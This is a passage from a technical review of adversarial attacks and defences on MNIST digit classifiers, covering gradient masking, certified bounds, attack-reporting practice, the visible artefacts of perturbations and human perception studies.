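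Schott and colleagues made this comparison on digits with four kinds of attack: those using exact gradients, those estimating gradients by changing one pixel at a time and measuring the change in scores, those computing perturbations on a substitute network, and decision-based attacks, which use only the classifier's final answer. One decision-based attack, the Boundary Attack, starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original while keeping the answer wrong. Another, the Pointwise Attack, adds black and white dots until the classifier errs, then restores every pixel it can while keeping the image misclassified.

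For each image and network they recorded the smallest successful perturbation. The median of these sizes is the budget at which accuracy falls to 50%. A clean image that the network already misclassifies counts as 0, and a failed attack counts as infinite. The table gives the median, then the accuracy at a fixed budget:

| Attack | Undefended network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
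| **$L_2$, accuracy at 1.5** | | |
| Basic iterative method | 1.1, 13% | 4.8, 88% |
| The same, estimated gradients | 1.1, 37% | 3.4, 88% |
| Transfer from a substitute | 1.1, 14% | 3.7, 94% |
| Pointwise Attack | 3.4, 91% | 1.9, 71% |
| Boundary Attack | 1.2, 21% | 1.4, 37% |
| All $L_2$ attacks | 1.1, 8% | 1.4, 35% |
| **$L_\infty$, accuracy at 0.3** | | |
| FGSM | 0.10, 4% | 0.45, 93% |
| FGSM, estimated gradients | 0.10, 21% | 0.47, 89% |
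| Basic iterative method | 0.08, 0% | 0.36, 90% |
| All $L_\infty$ attacks | 0.08, 0% | 0.34, 88% |
| **$L_0$, accuracy at 12 pixels** | | |
| All $L_0$ attacks | 9 pixels, 19% | 4 pixels, 0% |

The Boundary Attack and the gradient attacks find similar $L_2$ distances on the undefended network, but very different ones on the adversarially trained network. Mądry and colleagues tested the adversarially trained network with PGD, and their curve puts the median $L_2$ distance above 5, while the Boundary Attack found a median of 1.4. The true median can't be higher than 1.4, so most of the apparent $L_2$ robustness came from PGD's failure to find smaller perturbations. The adversarially trained network is only slightly more robust than the undefended one under $L_2$, and it is less robust under $L_0$.

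Within the $L_\infty$ ball used in training, the original result holds up much better. All the attacks combined reduced accuracy to 88%, close to the 89.3% that Mądry and colleagues reported.

Schott and colleagues said that the network "overfits" to the $L_\infty$ norm. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell object to the word because the network did what it was trained to do. They prove that a single decision boundary can't, in general, be the best for both $L_\infty$ and $L_2$. For two classes lying on concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, the best $L_\infty$ boundary comes so close to the inner sphere that its $L_2$ margin shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$. A low $L_2$ figure is therefore unsurprising, but the proof doesn't support the earlier estimate of 5.

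The choice of a single budget can also decide which defence looks better. At 0.3, the adversarially trained network scores 88%, and a generative classifier by Schott and colleagues, which first rounds the pixels to black or white, scores 77%. Their medians are 0.34 and 0.44, so at 0.35 the first scores 50% or below while the second scores 50% or above, and the ranking is reversed. Schott and colleagues concede that the generative classifier might have an unfair advantage, because its structure prevents attackers from computing gradients exactly.

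Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tried an even simpler attack without gradients. For each test image $x$, they projected every other test image $y$ onto the ball around $x$ and classified the result. With an $L_\infty$ budget, this means clipping $y-x$ to between −0.3 and 0.3 and adding the result to $x$, which lays a faint grey copy of $y$ over $x$ and dims the strokes of $x$ where $y$ has none. The attack needs about 10,000 queries per image and reduced the network's accuracy to 90.6%. It lowered accuracy more than one 100-step run of PGD did on the contest network, but less than 50 runs did. They report that the best white-box attack at the time, by Zheng, Chen and Ren, reduced accuracy to 88.79%.

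### How a threshold hides the gradient

Gradient masking is the condition in which a model's gradients vanish or mislead while adversarial examples still exist. The adversarially trained digit network allows a close look at it, because the three working filters in its first layer are simple thresholds. In the notation of Mądry and colleagues, a filter with weight $\alpha$ and bias $-\beta$ turns a pixel value $x$ into $\operatorname{ReLU}(\alpha x-\beta)$, whose derivative is

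$$\frac{d}{dx}\operatorname{ReLU}(\alpha x-\beta)=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if } x>\beta/\alpha\\ 0 & \text{if } x<\beta/\alpha\end{cases}$$

Backpropagation multiplies the gradient from the later layers by this derivative. If a pixel is below all three thresholds, its entry in the input gradient is exactly 0, even if brightening the pixel would greatly change the later layers' output. The sign of 0 is 0, so a gradient step leaves the pixel unchanged.

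Whether this counts as masking depends on where the threshold lies relative to the budget. Suppose all three thresholds are at 0.4 and the $L_\infty$ budget is 0.3. A black pixel can't get above 0.3, so the zero gradient is correct, and the network is immune to any allowed change in the black background.

If the thresholds are at 0.2, the gradient at a black pixel is still 0, but raising the pixel to 0.3 would take it past the threshold. FGSM misses this change because it leaves the pixel black. PGD may find it, because a random start between −0.3 and 0.3 puts one black pixel in six above 0.2, where the gradient is no longer blocked.

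An $L_2$ attack has more difficulty with the network whose thresholds are at 0.4, because the gradient at the clean image is 0 for every background pixel. A random start doesn't help, since a budget of 1.5 spread evenly over 784 pixels changes each one by only about 0.05. The same budget is enough to turn two background pixels fully white, which would certainly affect the network's output. This plausibly explains why $L_2$ gradient attacks did so badly against the network while the Boundary Attack, which begins with large changes, did well. It also fits the FGSM results, where accuracy was 89% under attack with estimated gradients and 93% with exact ones. An estimate compares the scores at two points some distance apart, so it can reflect a change that begins only beyond the threshold. Part of that gain may come from repetition, since Schott and colleagues ran the attack with several such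 distances.

Galloway and colleagues list the three non-zero weights as 1.34, 0.86 and 0.60 in one of the released networks, and 1.26, 0.80 and 0.52 in the other. To block a black pixel raised by 0.3, a filter with weight $\alpha$ needs a bias of size $\beta\ge0.3\alpha$, which is at least 0.40, 0.26 and 0.18 for the three filters in the first network. They report that the learned biases keep perturbations up to the training budget in the flat part of the ReLU.

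### Does the adversarially trained network mask its gradients?

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their name for gradient masking that the defence itself brings about. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) sets out the three types:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for instance because the defence contains a step without a useful derivative. Rounding each pixel to black or white does this, since the derivative of the rounding is 0 everywhere except at the jump.
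- Stochastic gradients vary from one run to the next because the defence randomises the network or its input.
- Exploding and vanishing gradients often come from defences that run a network many times, feeding each output back in as the next input.

Attackers can work around defences that use rounding or randomness. They can run the rounding as usual in the forward pass and treat its slope as 1 in the backward pass. For a randomised defence, they can average the gradient over ten or more runs.

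The defence of Mądry and colleagues was among the nine, and Athalye and colleagues believed it did not obfuscate gradients, since their optimisation-based attacks on it succeeded some of the time. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell claim the opposite. They base this on a toy problem with two parallel planes of points, one for each class, and a network with a single hidden layer of 100 units. After adversarial training, the loss gradient was nearly 0 around both planes and became large only near the boundary halfway between them. FGSM reached that boundary, but PGD stopped short of it. Athalye and colleagues had proposed that an iterated attack doing worse than a single-step attack is one sign of obfuscated gradients.

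The experiment doesn't support the claim very well. The basic iterative method also takes many steps using the same gradients, and it reached the boundary. By their own account, the difference was that FGSM and the basic iterative method ignore the gradient's magnitude and their version of PGD did not, so it moved slowly wherever the gradient was small. The PGD used on the digit network takes the sign of the gradient, so it doesn't have this problem. On MNIST, PGD also causes more errors than FGSM, which is the normal order.

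The network still masks its gradients to some extent. Croce and Hein's random search found errors on the MNIST network that Auto-PGD had missed, which shouldn't happen if the gradients were fully informative. Masking seems to raise measured accuracy by only about a percentage point for $L_\infty$ attacks at 0.3, since strong attacks of quite different kinds all end near 88%, but its effect is large for $L_2$ attacks. Athalye and colleagues were therefore broadly right about the norm and budget that the defence was built for, but their verdict shouldn't be extended to other norms.

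In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that five common signs of obfuscated gradients do not cover every case, although researchers had begun to treat them as a sufficient test. The paper focuses on defences that inject random noise into the network.

### Certified lower bounds

These checks can only lower the upper bound on the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. A proof that no perturbation below some size changes the answer gives a lower bound, and the true value lies between the two. The lower bound also helps test the attack's code, because an attack that appears to succeed below a valid lower bound must contain a mistake.

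The generative classifier of Schott and colleagues allows a short derivation. For each digit, the classifier has a separate model that can draw images of that digit, and it looks for the drawing closest to the input. Let $a$ be the $L_2$ distance to the closest drawing of the correct digit and $d$ the distance to the closest drawing of any other. A perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ can raise the first distance to at most $a+\varepsilon$ and lower the second to no less than $d-\varepsilon$. The correct digit stays closer as long as

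$$a+\varepsilon < d-\varepsilon, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \varepsilon < \frac{d-a}{2}$$

The full bound has a further term for how typical each drawing is. This bound averages 0.69 over the MNIST test set, while the best attacks have a median of 2.3. A mean and a median are not strictly comparable, but the gap is wide, and the true robustness could lie anywhere in it. The bound also assumes that the search finds the closest drawing. Schott and colleagues think it nearly always does, because they try 8,000 random starting points per digit, but this is not a formal proof.

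Mądry and colleagues gave no certificate of robustness for their network. There is good evidence that its accuracy under attack is 88% to 89%, because many attacks over several years have failed to lower it further, but a new attack could still do so.

### A 20-step attack from 2026

Hummel and colleagues attacked their undefended digit network with 20 steps of PGD, each of size 0.01. Together, these steps can move a pixel by at most 0.20, but their largest budget was 0.30. If they had started from the clean image, the attack could not have used the last third of that budget.

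They did use a random start. If the code clips the starting image to the valid range in the usual way, half of the black pixels begin at 0 and can still only reach 0.20. A third of them begin at 0.1 or higher and can reach the full 0.30. The attack therefore covers part of the missing range. FGSM has no such limit, because it moves each pixel by the whole budget at once, so this is a setting in which PGD might have lost to FGSM. It did not:

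| Budget | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under FGSM | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 97.58% | 97.67% | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 93.90% | 95.03% | 1.13 |
| 0.10 | 75.14% | 84.62% | 9.48 |
| 0.15 | 32.47% | 60.20% | 27.73 |
| 0.20 | 6.02% | 27.89% | 21.87 |
| 0.30 | 0.41% | 1.72% | 1.31 |

Accuracy falls with each increase in budget under both attacks, and PGD lowers it more at every budget. Running only 20 steps does not affect the conclusion at 0.30, where a perfect attack could lower accuracy by only another 0.41 points. It could matter more at 0.10 and 0.15, where the network still classifies many images correctly. The steps at those budgets add up to enough distance for black and white pixels, but the study reports neither a longer run nor a gradient-free attack, so 75.14% and 32.47% are only loose upper bounds on accuracy under the strongest possible attack. Twenty steps would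 also be a poor test of a defended network, where lowering accuracy by the last few points takes far more work.

Accuracy was stable across the study's five runs at 0.15 with different random starts, ranging from 32.36% to 32.54%. Restarts could still make the attack stronger, because each run may leave a different set of images correctly classified. Counting an image as robust only if it was classified correctly in all five runs could give a lower figure.

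Hummel and colleagues also tried a simple defence, which rounds every pixel to one of 16 grey levels before classification. Accuracy at 0.15 rose from 32.47% to 46.56%. But they computed the attacked images on the network without the rounding, so 46.56% is the accuracy against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. Nobody has yet run an adaptive attack, which would include the rounding in the forward pass and ignore it in the backward pass. Hummel and colleagues present the defence as an illustration and don't claim that it is robust.

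### Standard attacks and recent guidance

Many researchers now run AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks by Croce and Hein, in place of a PGD attack that they have tuned themselves. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) used it on 1,024 validation images at several $L_\infty$ budgets and gives its main components:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, untargeted;
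- Auto-PGD aimed at particular wrong classes, with a margin loss rescaled so that multiplying all the scores by a constant has no effect;
- a targeted version of the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer;
- Square Attack, a random search without gradients.

AutoAttack has no settings to tune, checks its own convergence, and includes Square Attack, which needs no gradients, for comparison with the gradient-based attacks. This makes researchers much less likely to test a defence with a weak attack by accident. However, a fixed set of attacks can't adapt to a new defence, and Carlini and colleagues recommend adaptive attacks as well in their checklist. They also warn against running many nearly identical attacks, which can fill a table without adding much evidence.

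A poor implementation can weaken even a well-chosen attack. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) attribute unreliable robustness results to mismatched models, unverified implementations and unequal amounts of computation. Their benchmark, AttackBench, runs existing implementations of gradient attacks under the same conditions and ranks them by how close they come to the best result. Naming "PGD" and listing all its settings therefore doesn't fully describe an attack on a digit classifier, because two libraries may implement PGD differently.

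### What a report of an attack must state

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the attack and to judge how much a stronger one might change:

- the norm, the budget and the pixel scale, with the clean accuracy alongside;
- which test images the attack used and how many, since the first half of the MNIST test set is harder than the second;
- the loss, the step size, the number of steps, the number of starts, and whether the first start is random or the clean image;
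- whether an image counts as robust after surviving one run or only after surviving all of them;
- accuracy at several budgets, including one large enough to bring it to zero;
- the results of at least one attack without gradients and, if there is a defence, of an attack designed against it;
- the software and its version, and preferably the network's weights.

The start rule is easy to leave out of a report, but in the study by Hummel and colleagues it determined whether the attack was limited to 0.20 or could use the whole budget of 0.30 on at least some pixels. They reported both the rule and the random seed.

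## What the perturbed digits look like

A clean MNIST digit has a black background. After an FGSM step with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3, roughly half of the background pixels turn dark grey and the rest stay black. This pattern follows from the update rule and the clipping, so most of an attacked digit's appearance can be predicted without running the attack.

### What each attack leaves behind

At ε = 0.3, FGSM raises a black pixel with a positive gradient to 0.3, while clipping keeps one with a negative gradient at 0. Where the sign varies from pixel to pixel, the black background becomes speckled with grey. White pixels stay at 1 or drop to 0.7, which leaves dull patches in the stroke. Edge pixels at 0.5 move to 0.2 or 0.8, which makes the outline ragged. Vaishnavi, Cong and colleagues (2019) note in *Can Attention Masks Improve Adversarial Robustness?* that the noise on an ordinary network's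 adversarial digits covers the whole image, including background that seems to carry no information about the digit.

PGD produces more shades of grey than FGSM. If a pixel's gradient keeps the same sign, the pixel normally ends at the edge of its range, as under FGSM. If the sign changes between steps, the pixel's value reverses direction and may end anywhere in the range. Where the gradient is exactly 0 throughout, the pixel keeps its random starting value, so some of the speckle can be noise that doesn't help the attack. Short runs, such as the 20 steps that Hummel and colleagues used, also leave some pixels partway to the edge.

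An $L_2$ step changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient, which gives a few strong changes and many faint ones. In Ismalej and colleagues' one-step experiments, the largest pixel change was 0.269, about five times what each pixel would get if the same $L_2$ size were spread evenly.

Lyu and colleagues' MNIST images look unchanged at first glance with an $L_2$ perturbation of size 1, so they raised the size to 10. A 2 then lost its bottom right corner and turned into a 7, a 3 gained enough ink to become an 8, and a 6 lost one part and gained another to become a 5. The strongest changes here lie on and near the strokes. But a perturbation of size 10 is large enough to erase a typical digit completely, so these images show the direction of the attack, not how it normally looks.

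With an $L_0$ budget, the attack leaves isolated white dots on the background or black holes in the strokes. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* explains that these pixels are easy to see because they usually differ completely from their neighbours. *SparseFool* (2018), which introduces an attack of this kind, describes the noise as negligible when very few pixels change and quite perceptible when more do.

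An attacker can also avoid bright dots. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) describes a version of a few-pixel attack that only darkens pixels. The attack still turned sample digits of every class into each of the other nine, and the changes seemed harder to see than those made by brightening pixels. One likely reason is that darkening can't mark a black background.

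### Why the same budget shows more on a digit

People notice a change more easily in a smooth area than in a textured one, an effect called texture masking. *GreedyFool* (2020) illustrates it with a photograph in which 3-by-3 blocks changed by 100 grey levels are easy to see in a smooth region but hard to see in a textured one. The paper measures texture by the standard deviation of the pixel values in a 3-by-3 window.

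On a digit's background, away from the strokes, this standard deviation is 0. A common attack budget for colour photographs is 8/255 (about 0.031). If an attacker raises half of the black pixels by this amount, the standard deviation rises to about 0.016. In a textured part of a photograph where the standard deviation is 0.15, changes of ±0.031 that are uncorrelated with the texture raise it only to 0.153.

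The usual budget for digits, 0.3, allows each pixel to change by up to 76.5 grey values out of 255. *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks* (Graese, Rozsa and Boult, 2016) puts the difference that people can see when comparing images at 5 to 10 grey values.

The least visible attack in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* limits each pixel's change according to how much the image varies there along the row and along the column. If the image is uniform in either direction, the limit is 0. On a digit, the attack therefore cannot change a background pixel whose left and right neighbours, or upper and lower neighbours, are both black. It could not produce speckle and would have to change pixels mainly at the edges of strokes.

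*Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019) makes the perturbation smooth in flat areas and allows noise only where the image has texture. On a digit, this would probably replace the speckle with soft grey shading, which could still be visible against the black background.

### Measuring the artefacts

A single norm does not show where the change lies, so it helps to measure background and stroke pixels separately. According to *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019), about 82% of MNIST pixels are near 0 and 8% near 1, with the rest spread fairly evenly between 0.1 and 0.9. An idealised digit with 640 black, 60 white and 84 grey pixels comes close to this. If each group has equal numbers of positive and negative gradients, FGSM with a budget of 0.3 gives:

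| Pixels | Number | Changed | Mean absolute change | Share of squared $L_2$ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 640 | 320 | 0.150 | 76% |
| White | 60 | 30 | 0.150 | 7% |
| Grey | 84 | 84 | 0.275 | 17% |
| All | 784 | 434 | 0.163 | 100% |

Clipping reduces the perturbation's $L_2$ norm from 8.4 to 6.2. The background contributes about three quarters of the squared norm after clipping, although the grey edge pixels change more on average.

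Shirian and colleagues use another measure, the effective support, which estimates how many values share the change:

$$S_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_1^2}{\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2}$$

If $k$ pixels change by equal amounts, $S_{\text{eff}}$ is $k$, and it falls as the change becomes concentrated in fewer pixels. The idealised digit has an $S_{\text{eff}}$ of 431. For FGSM at a budget of 0.125, Ismalej and colleagues measured average perturbation sizes of 55.8 in $L_1$ and 2.63 in $L_2$, which give an $S_{\text{eff}}$ of about 450, so the simple model describes real attacked digits quite well.

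Many papers on photographs also report SSIM, the structural similarity index. It compares two images window by window and averages the results, with 1 meaning that they are identical. For windows with means $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$, variances $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$, and covariance $\sigma_{xy}$,

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$$

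With pixels between 0 and 1, the usual constants are $C_1=0.0001$ and $C_2=0.0009$, as *Understanding SSIM* (2020) sets out. In a window that was entirely black, $\mu_x$, $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_{xy}$ are all 0, which leaves

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{C_1}{\mu_y^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{C_2}{\sigma_y^2+C_2}$$

If an attack raises half of the pixels in a black window by $\varepsilon$, the window's mean $\mu_y$ and standard deviation $\sigma_y$ both equal $\varepsilon/2$. The SSIM score is 0.45 at $\varepsilon = 0.02$, 0.01 at 0.1 and 0.0002 at 0.3. SSIM therefore drops sharply for speckle only about 5 grey levels bright, but differs little between $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 0.3.

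*Understanding SSIM* shows the same problem with plain images. A black image and a uniform grey of 2/255 get a low score although they look almost the same, while two nearly white images with the same difference get a score of almost 1. The score therefore depends on whether digits are white on black or black on white. Raising every pixel in an all-black window by 0.1 gives a score of 0.01, but inverting both images changes the score to 0.99.

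SSIM also depends on the size of the window. The original SSIM uses an 11-by-11-pixel window, which covers 39% of the width of an MNIST image. The software library scikit-image, which is widely used, defaults to 7 by 7, according to *Image Thresholding* (2026). *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021) warns that small windows give noisier estimates and large ones lose local detail. Two SSIM figures for digits are therefore comparable only if they were computed with the same window and the same polarity.

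LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares the internal features that a neural network computes for two images. The standard versions use networks trained on colour photographs. A digit image has one grey channel, so the user has to copy it into three channels and may have to enlarge the image before the network can process it. There is little reason to assume that these distances match what people see on a 28-by-28 digit. Even for photographs, Shirian and colleagues treat a lower LPIPS as lower measured distortion, not as proof that a change is invisible.

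Neither measure has a simple projection like those for the norm balls. *DASH* (Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds $1-\text{SSIM}$ to the loss as a penalty. The method was tested on colour images. On MNIST, the penalty would probably move the perturbation from the background to the strokes, because SSIM drops sharply when black areas change even slightly.

For digits, the number of changed pixels, the $L_2$ size of the perturbation after clipping, and separate averages for background and stroke are easier to interpret than either perceptual score.

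### Large changes in a few pixels

A large $L_\infty$ size does not always mean a heavily marked image. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, attacked the MNIST contest network of Mądry and colleagues without keeping to its 0.3 limit. They used the elastic-net attack, which minimises

$$c\,f(x+\delta) + \beta\,\lVert\delta\rVert_1 + \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2$$

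Here $f$ penalises images that do not yet fool the classifier by a required margin, called the confidence. The $L_1$ term favours changes to few pixels. They made each adversarial image on three undefended networks at once and then tested whether it transferred to the contest network. The untargeted results on 1,000 test images were as follows, with sizes averaged over the successful images and the effective support calculated from those averages:

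| Attack | Success | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ | Effective support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.3 | 0.80 | 416 |
| Elastic-net, confidence 10 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.6 | 0.80 | 53 |
| Elastic-net, confidence 30 | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.2 | 0.97 | 67 |
| Elastic-net, confidence 50 | 99.6% | 57.7 | 5.8 | 1.00 | 98 |

The PGD images and the elastic-net images at confidence 10 have the same average $L_\infty$ size, but their total change differs by a factor of 14. Sharma and Chen show them side by side and find little visible distortion in the elastic-net images. They report obvious noise in PGD images even at a budget of 0.3, where the attack transfers poorly.

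This is good evidence that $L_\infty$ alone is a poor measure of visible damage. It is weaker evidence that the elastic-net attack can fool this network inconspicuously, because the elastic-net images in the comparison come from a setting that succeeded only 39.9% of the time. Raising the success rate to 94.5% took almost 80% more total change. The comparison also puts PGD at a disadvantage, since a budget of 0.8 is more than enough to replace every digit with uniform grey. The authors judged the images' appearance themselves, from a few pictures.

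An $L_1$ attack does not always need such large changes. In the experiments of Shirian and colleagues, capping the change to each colour value spread the perturbation out with little loss of success against ordinarily trained networks. At about the same $L_1$ size, the median effective support of one attack rose from 37 values to 90 on CIFAR-10 and from 215 to about 1,770 on ImageNet. In a separate ImageNet comparison, a cap of 4/255 lowered the median LPIPS by about 68%.

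By contrast, on both of the tested networks trained against $L_\infty$ attacks, the $L_1$ version of Auto-PGD fell below 95% of its original success rate under every cap tried. The contest network is also $L_\infty$-trained. A perturbation with a cap of 0.3 lies inside the $L_\infty$ ball of radius 0.3, where the strongest known attacks on this network cause errors on only about 12% of the test images. Any $L_1$ attack that succeeds on most digits must therefore change some pixels by more than 0.3.

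### Removing the artefacts

Binarisation rounds every pixel to black or white, usually at a threshold of 0.5. At a budget of 0.3, this removes all background speckle and the dull patches in solid strokes, but it does not reliably restore the grey edges. An edge pixel at 0.45 would normally become black, but it becomes white if the attack raises it by 0.06, so the attacked digit can still have a different outline.

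Graese and colleagues applied FGSM to a digit network and increased the budget for each image until the network misclassified it. Binarising these images, with a threshold chosen automatically for each one, raised accuracy from 0% to 99.24%. But they computed the perturbations on the network without binarisation, so an attacker who knew about the binarisation might have targeted the grey edges.

Schott and colleagues binarised the images in both training and testing, and their gradient attacks treated the threshold as if it had a slope of 1. The binarised network classified 98.5% of clean images correctly. All attacks combined reduced its accuracy to 64% at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3 and to 50% at 0.34.

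*Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports a better result for a similar defence, an error rate of at most 11.4% under one iterated attack. Schott and colleagues used a wider set of attacks, but this explains only a little of the gap, because the basic iterative method alone reduced their network's accuracy to 70%. The rest must come from differences in the networks or the attacks' settings, such as how each one handled the threshold.

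Even 64% is high for a network with no adversarial training, since the same attacks reduced the plain network's accuracy to 0%. Because these images are nearly black and white, a high $L_\infty$ accuracy may show only that the classifier ignores shades of grey. Schott and colleagues also say that the adversarially trained network does not perform much better than binarisation. This is true of the median perturbation size, which is 0.34 for both networks, but at a budget of 0.3 the adversarially trained network has an accuracy of 88%.

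Binarisation gives no such protection under $L_2$. The binarised network's median distance to an adversarial example was 0.9, compared with 1.1 for the plain network, and its accuracy at a budget of 1.5 was 3%, compared with 8%. An attacker only needs to raise a pixel to 0.5 for the classifier to treat it as fully white. For a black pixel, this adds 0.25 to the squared $L_2$ distance, whereas a full flip would add 1. For a pixel at 0.4, it adds only 0.01. After each attack, Schott and colleagues set every pixel to either its original value or 0.5, which made the perturbations smaller without changing the network's answers.

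Small additions to the attack can also defeat the threshold. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* rotated the digits by 20° before running the iterated attack, and accuracy fell to 65% for both the binarised network and the adversarially trained one. Without the attack, both networks misclassified fewer than 5% of the rotated digits. Flipping five random pixels as well as rotating the digits and running the attack reduced the accuracy of both to below 50%. Binarisation can't remove flipped pixels because they have changed completely from black to white or from white to black.

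Vaishnavi and colleagues suggest that binarisation works on digits mainly because it separates the digit from the background. They tested this on colour images by blacking out everything except the object and letting PGD change only the object's pixels. For ordinarily trained networks, accuracy under attack rose from 18.7% to 38.4% on traffic signs, but only from 2.3% to 3.0% on a set of everyday objects. A clean background seems to be only part of the explanation. On digits, binarisation also restores the inside of the strokes, which a background mask does not.

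The threshold can also remove a change that affects how people read the digit. A new stroke drawn at a brightness of 0.45 disappears, and *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives examples of digits that people label differently but that become identical after binarisation.

### The smallest adversarial images for each classifier

The appearance of an adversarial image also depends on the classifier. Schott and colleagues took one random image of each digit and, for every classifier, displayed the smallest $L_2$ perturbation that any of their attacks had found. The table gives the median size over the test set together with their descriptions of the images:

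| Classifier | Median $L_2$ size | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1.1 | Almost imperceptible changes |
| Binarised network | 0.9 | Almost imperceptible changes |
| Nearest neighbour | 1.5 | Some blends of two digits |
| Adversarially trained network | 1.4 | Clearly visible changes that make little sense |
| Generative classifier with binarisation | 1.3 | Often between two digits |
| Generative classifier | 2.3 | Often between two digits |

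The descriptions cover only a few images and come from the people who built the generative classifiers. Still, they do not simply follow the $L_2$ size of the perturbations. The perturbations for the adversarially trained network and the binarised generative classifier are almost equally large, but only those for the generative classifier tend to look like digits.

The way each classifier reaches its answer explains much of this. Suppose a nearest neighbour classifier has stored an image $a$ of the correct digit and an image $b$ of another. An input $x$ gets the wrong label once $x+\delta$ is closer to $b$ than to $a$, which requires

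$$2\,\delta\cdot(b-a) > \lVert x-b\rVert_2^2 - \lVert x-a\rVert_2^2$$

The shortest perturbation that achieves this points along $b-a$. It adds ink where only $b$ has ink and removes it where only $a$ has ink, so the result is a blend of the two digits. The generative classifier works similarly but compares the input with drawings that its models produce, so an attacker has to make the image resemble a drawing of another digit to fool it.

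A plain network does not compare the input with whole digits, and ordinary training does not require its input gradient to look like a digit, so small scattered changes can be enough to change its prediction. In the adversarially trained network, the first-layer thresholds block most small changes to individual pixels. The attacker has to make larger changes, which are easier to see but still don't have to form part of another digit.

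## Whether people still read the same digit

Papers on adversarial examples often call a perturbation "imperceptible". The word covers three separate claims: people see no difference when they compare the attacked image with the original, people who see only the attacked image do not suspect tampering, and people still read the same digit.

The visibility of a perturbation doesn't determine whether people still read the same digit. An FGSM digit with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3 probably still reads as the same digit, because a white stroke stays at least 0.4 brighter than the originally black background, but anyone comparing it with the original would see the speckle. Conversely, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, and someone who sees only the 5 may have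 no reason to suspect a change.

Robust accuracy counts the original label as correct everywhere in the norm ball, which makes sense only if people would still give that label. Visible artefacts do not matter here unless they change which digit people read.

### Noticing a difference from the original

The studies of this question used photographs. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, attacked 12 photographs with six gradient-based methods, including FGSM and PGD, at five strengths each. They showed each of the 360 results beside its original to 18 people, who rated the damage from 5 (imperceptible) to 1 (very annoying). The table shows how closely some common measures followed the average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match:

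| Measure | Linear correlation, after fitting a curve | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | 0.885 | 0.915 |
| $L_2$ | 0.914 | 0.958 |
| $L_\infty$ | 0.517 | 0.645 |
| SSIM | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| Peak signal-to-noise ratio | 0.962 | 0.958 |
| Most apparent distortion (MAD) | 0.977 | 0.973 |

Fezza and colleagues conclude that $L_p$ norms are unsuitable for measuring visible damage. That seems too strong for $L_2$. The peak signal-to-noise ratio is the $L_2$ size on a logarithmic scale, so the two rank images of equal dimensions identically, and both rank visible damage slightly better than SSIM does. $L_\infty$ does much worse, but the experiment pooled attacks that spread a change over the whole image with attacks that concentrate it, so two images with the same largest change can look very different. Within a single attack, a larger $L_\infty$ budget would probably come with more visible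 damage.

A good correlation over a wide range of damage does not show that any norm can predict the exact point at which people first see a change. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* with photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat. Participants pressed a key to strengthen a perturbation step by step and stopped when they noticed a difference. Of 68 people, 42 passed the attention checks.

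The test doesn't require knowing which norm is right. A perturbation that changes $s$ colour values by $a$ each has size $a\,s^{1/p}$, so two perturbations with the same $s$ and $a$ have the same size for every $p$. If any of these norms matched perception, people would notice both at the same $a$. In the cat image, Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values, either scattered at random or grouped around the eyes. The median participant noticed the scattered change at 62 steps out of 255 and the change around the eyes at 37.

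Another comparison conflicts with all the norms. On the panda image, people noticed a change to a central square at a median of 6 steps and a change to the whole image at 9.5. The whole-image change includes every pixel of the square, so at the same strength it is at least as large under any $p$-norm. Sen and colleagues suggest that the edge of the square stood out against the black-and-white animal.

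SSIM and distances between a neural network's internal features also failed as exact measures. The norm with $p=3$ came closest among the measures tested, but it still varied considerably. Few attack papers had checked any of this. Of the 32 papers Sen and colleagues surveyed, 27 used pixel norms, about half of them because earlier papers had.

None of the studies cited here measured how noticeable the changes to PGD digits are. At a budget of 0.3, a person comparing the altered digit with the original side by side would almost certainly see a change, because the change to a background pixel can be many times the visible difference that Graese and colleagues give. This is less certain at 0.02, which allows a change of about 5 grey levels, the bottom of their range. Visibility thresholds from photographs are of little help because a digit's background has no texture.

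### Suspecting an image seen alone

People reading a digit usually have no original to compare it with. Sen and colleagues list this as a limitation of their experiment, in which participants could always look back at the clean photograph.

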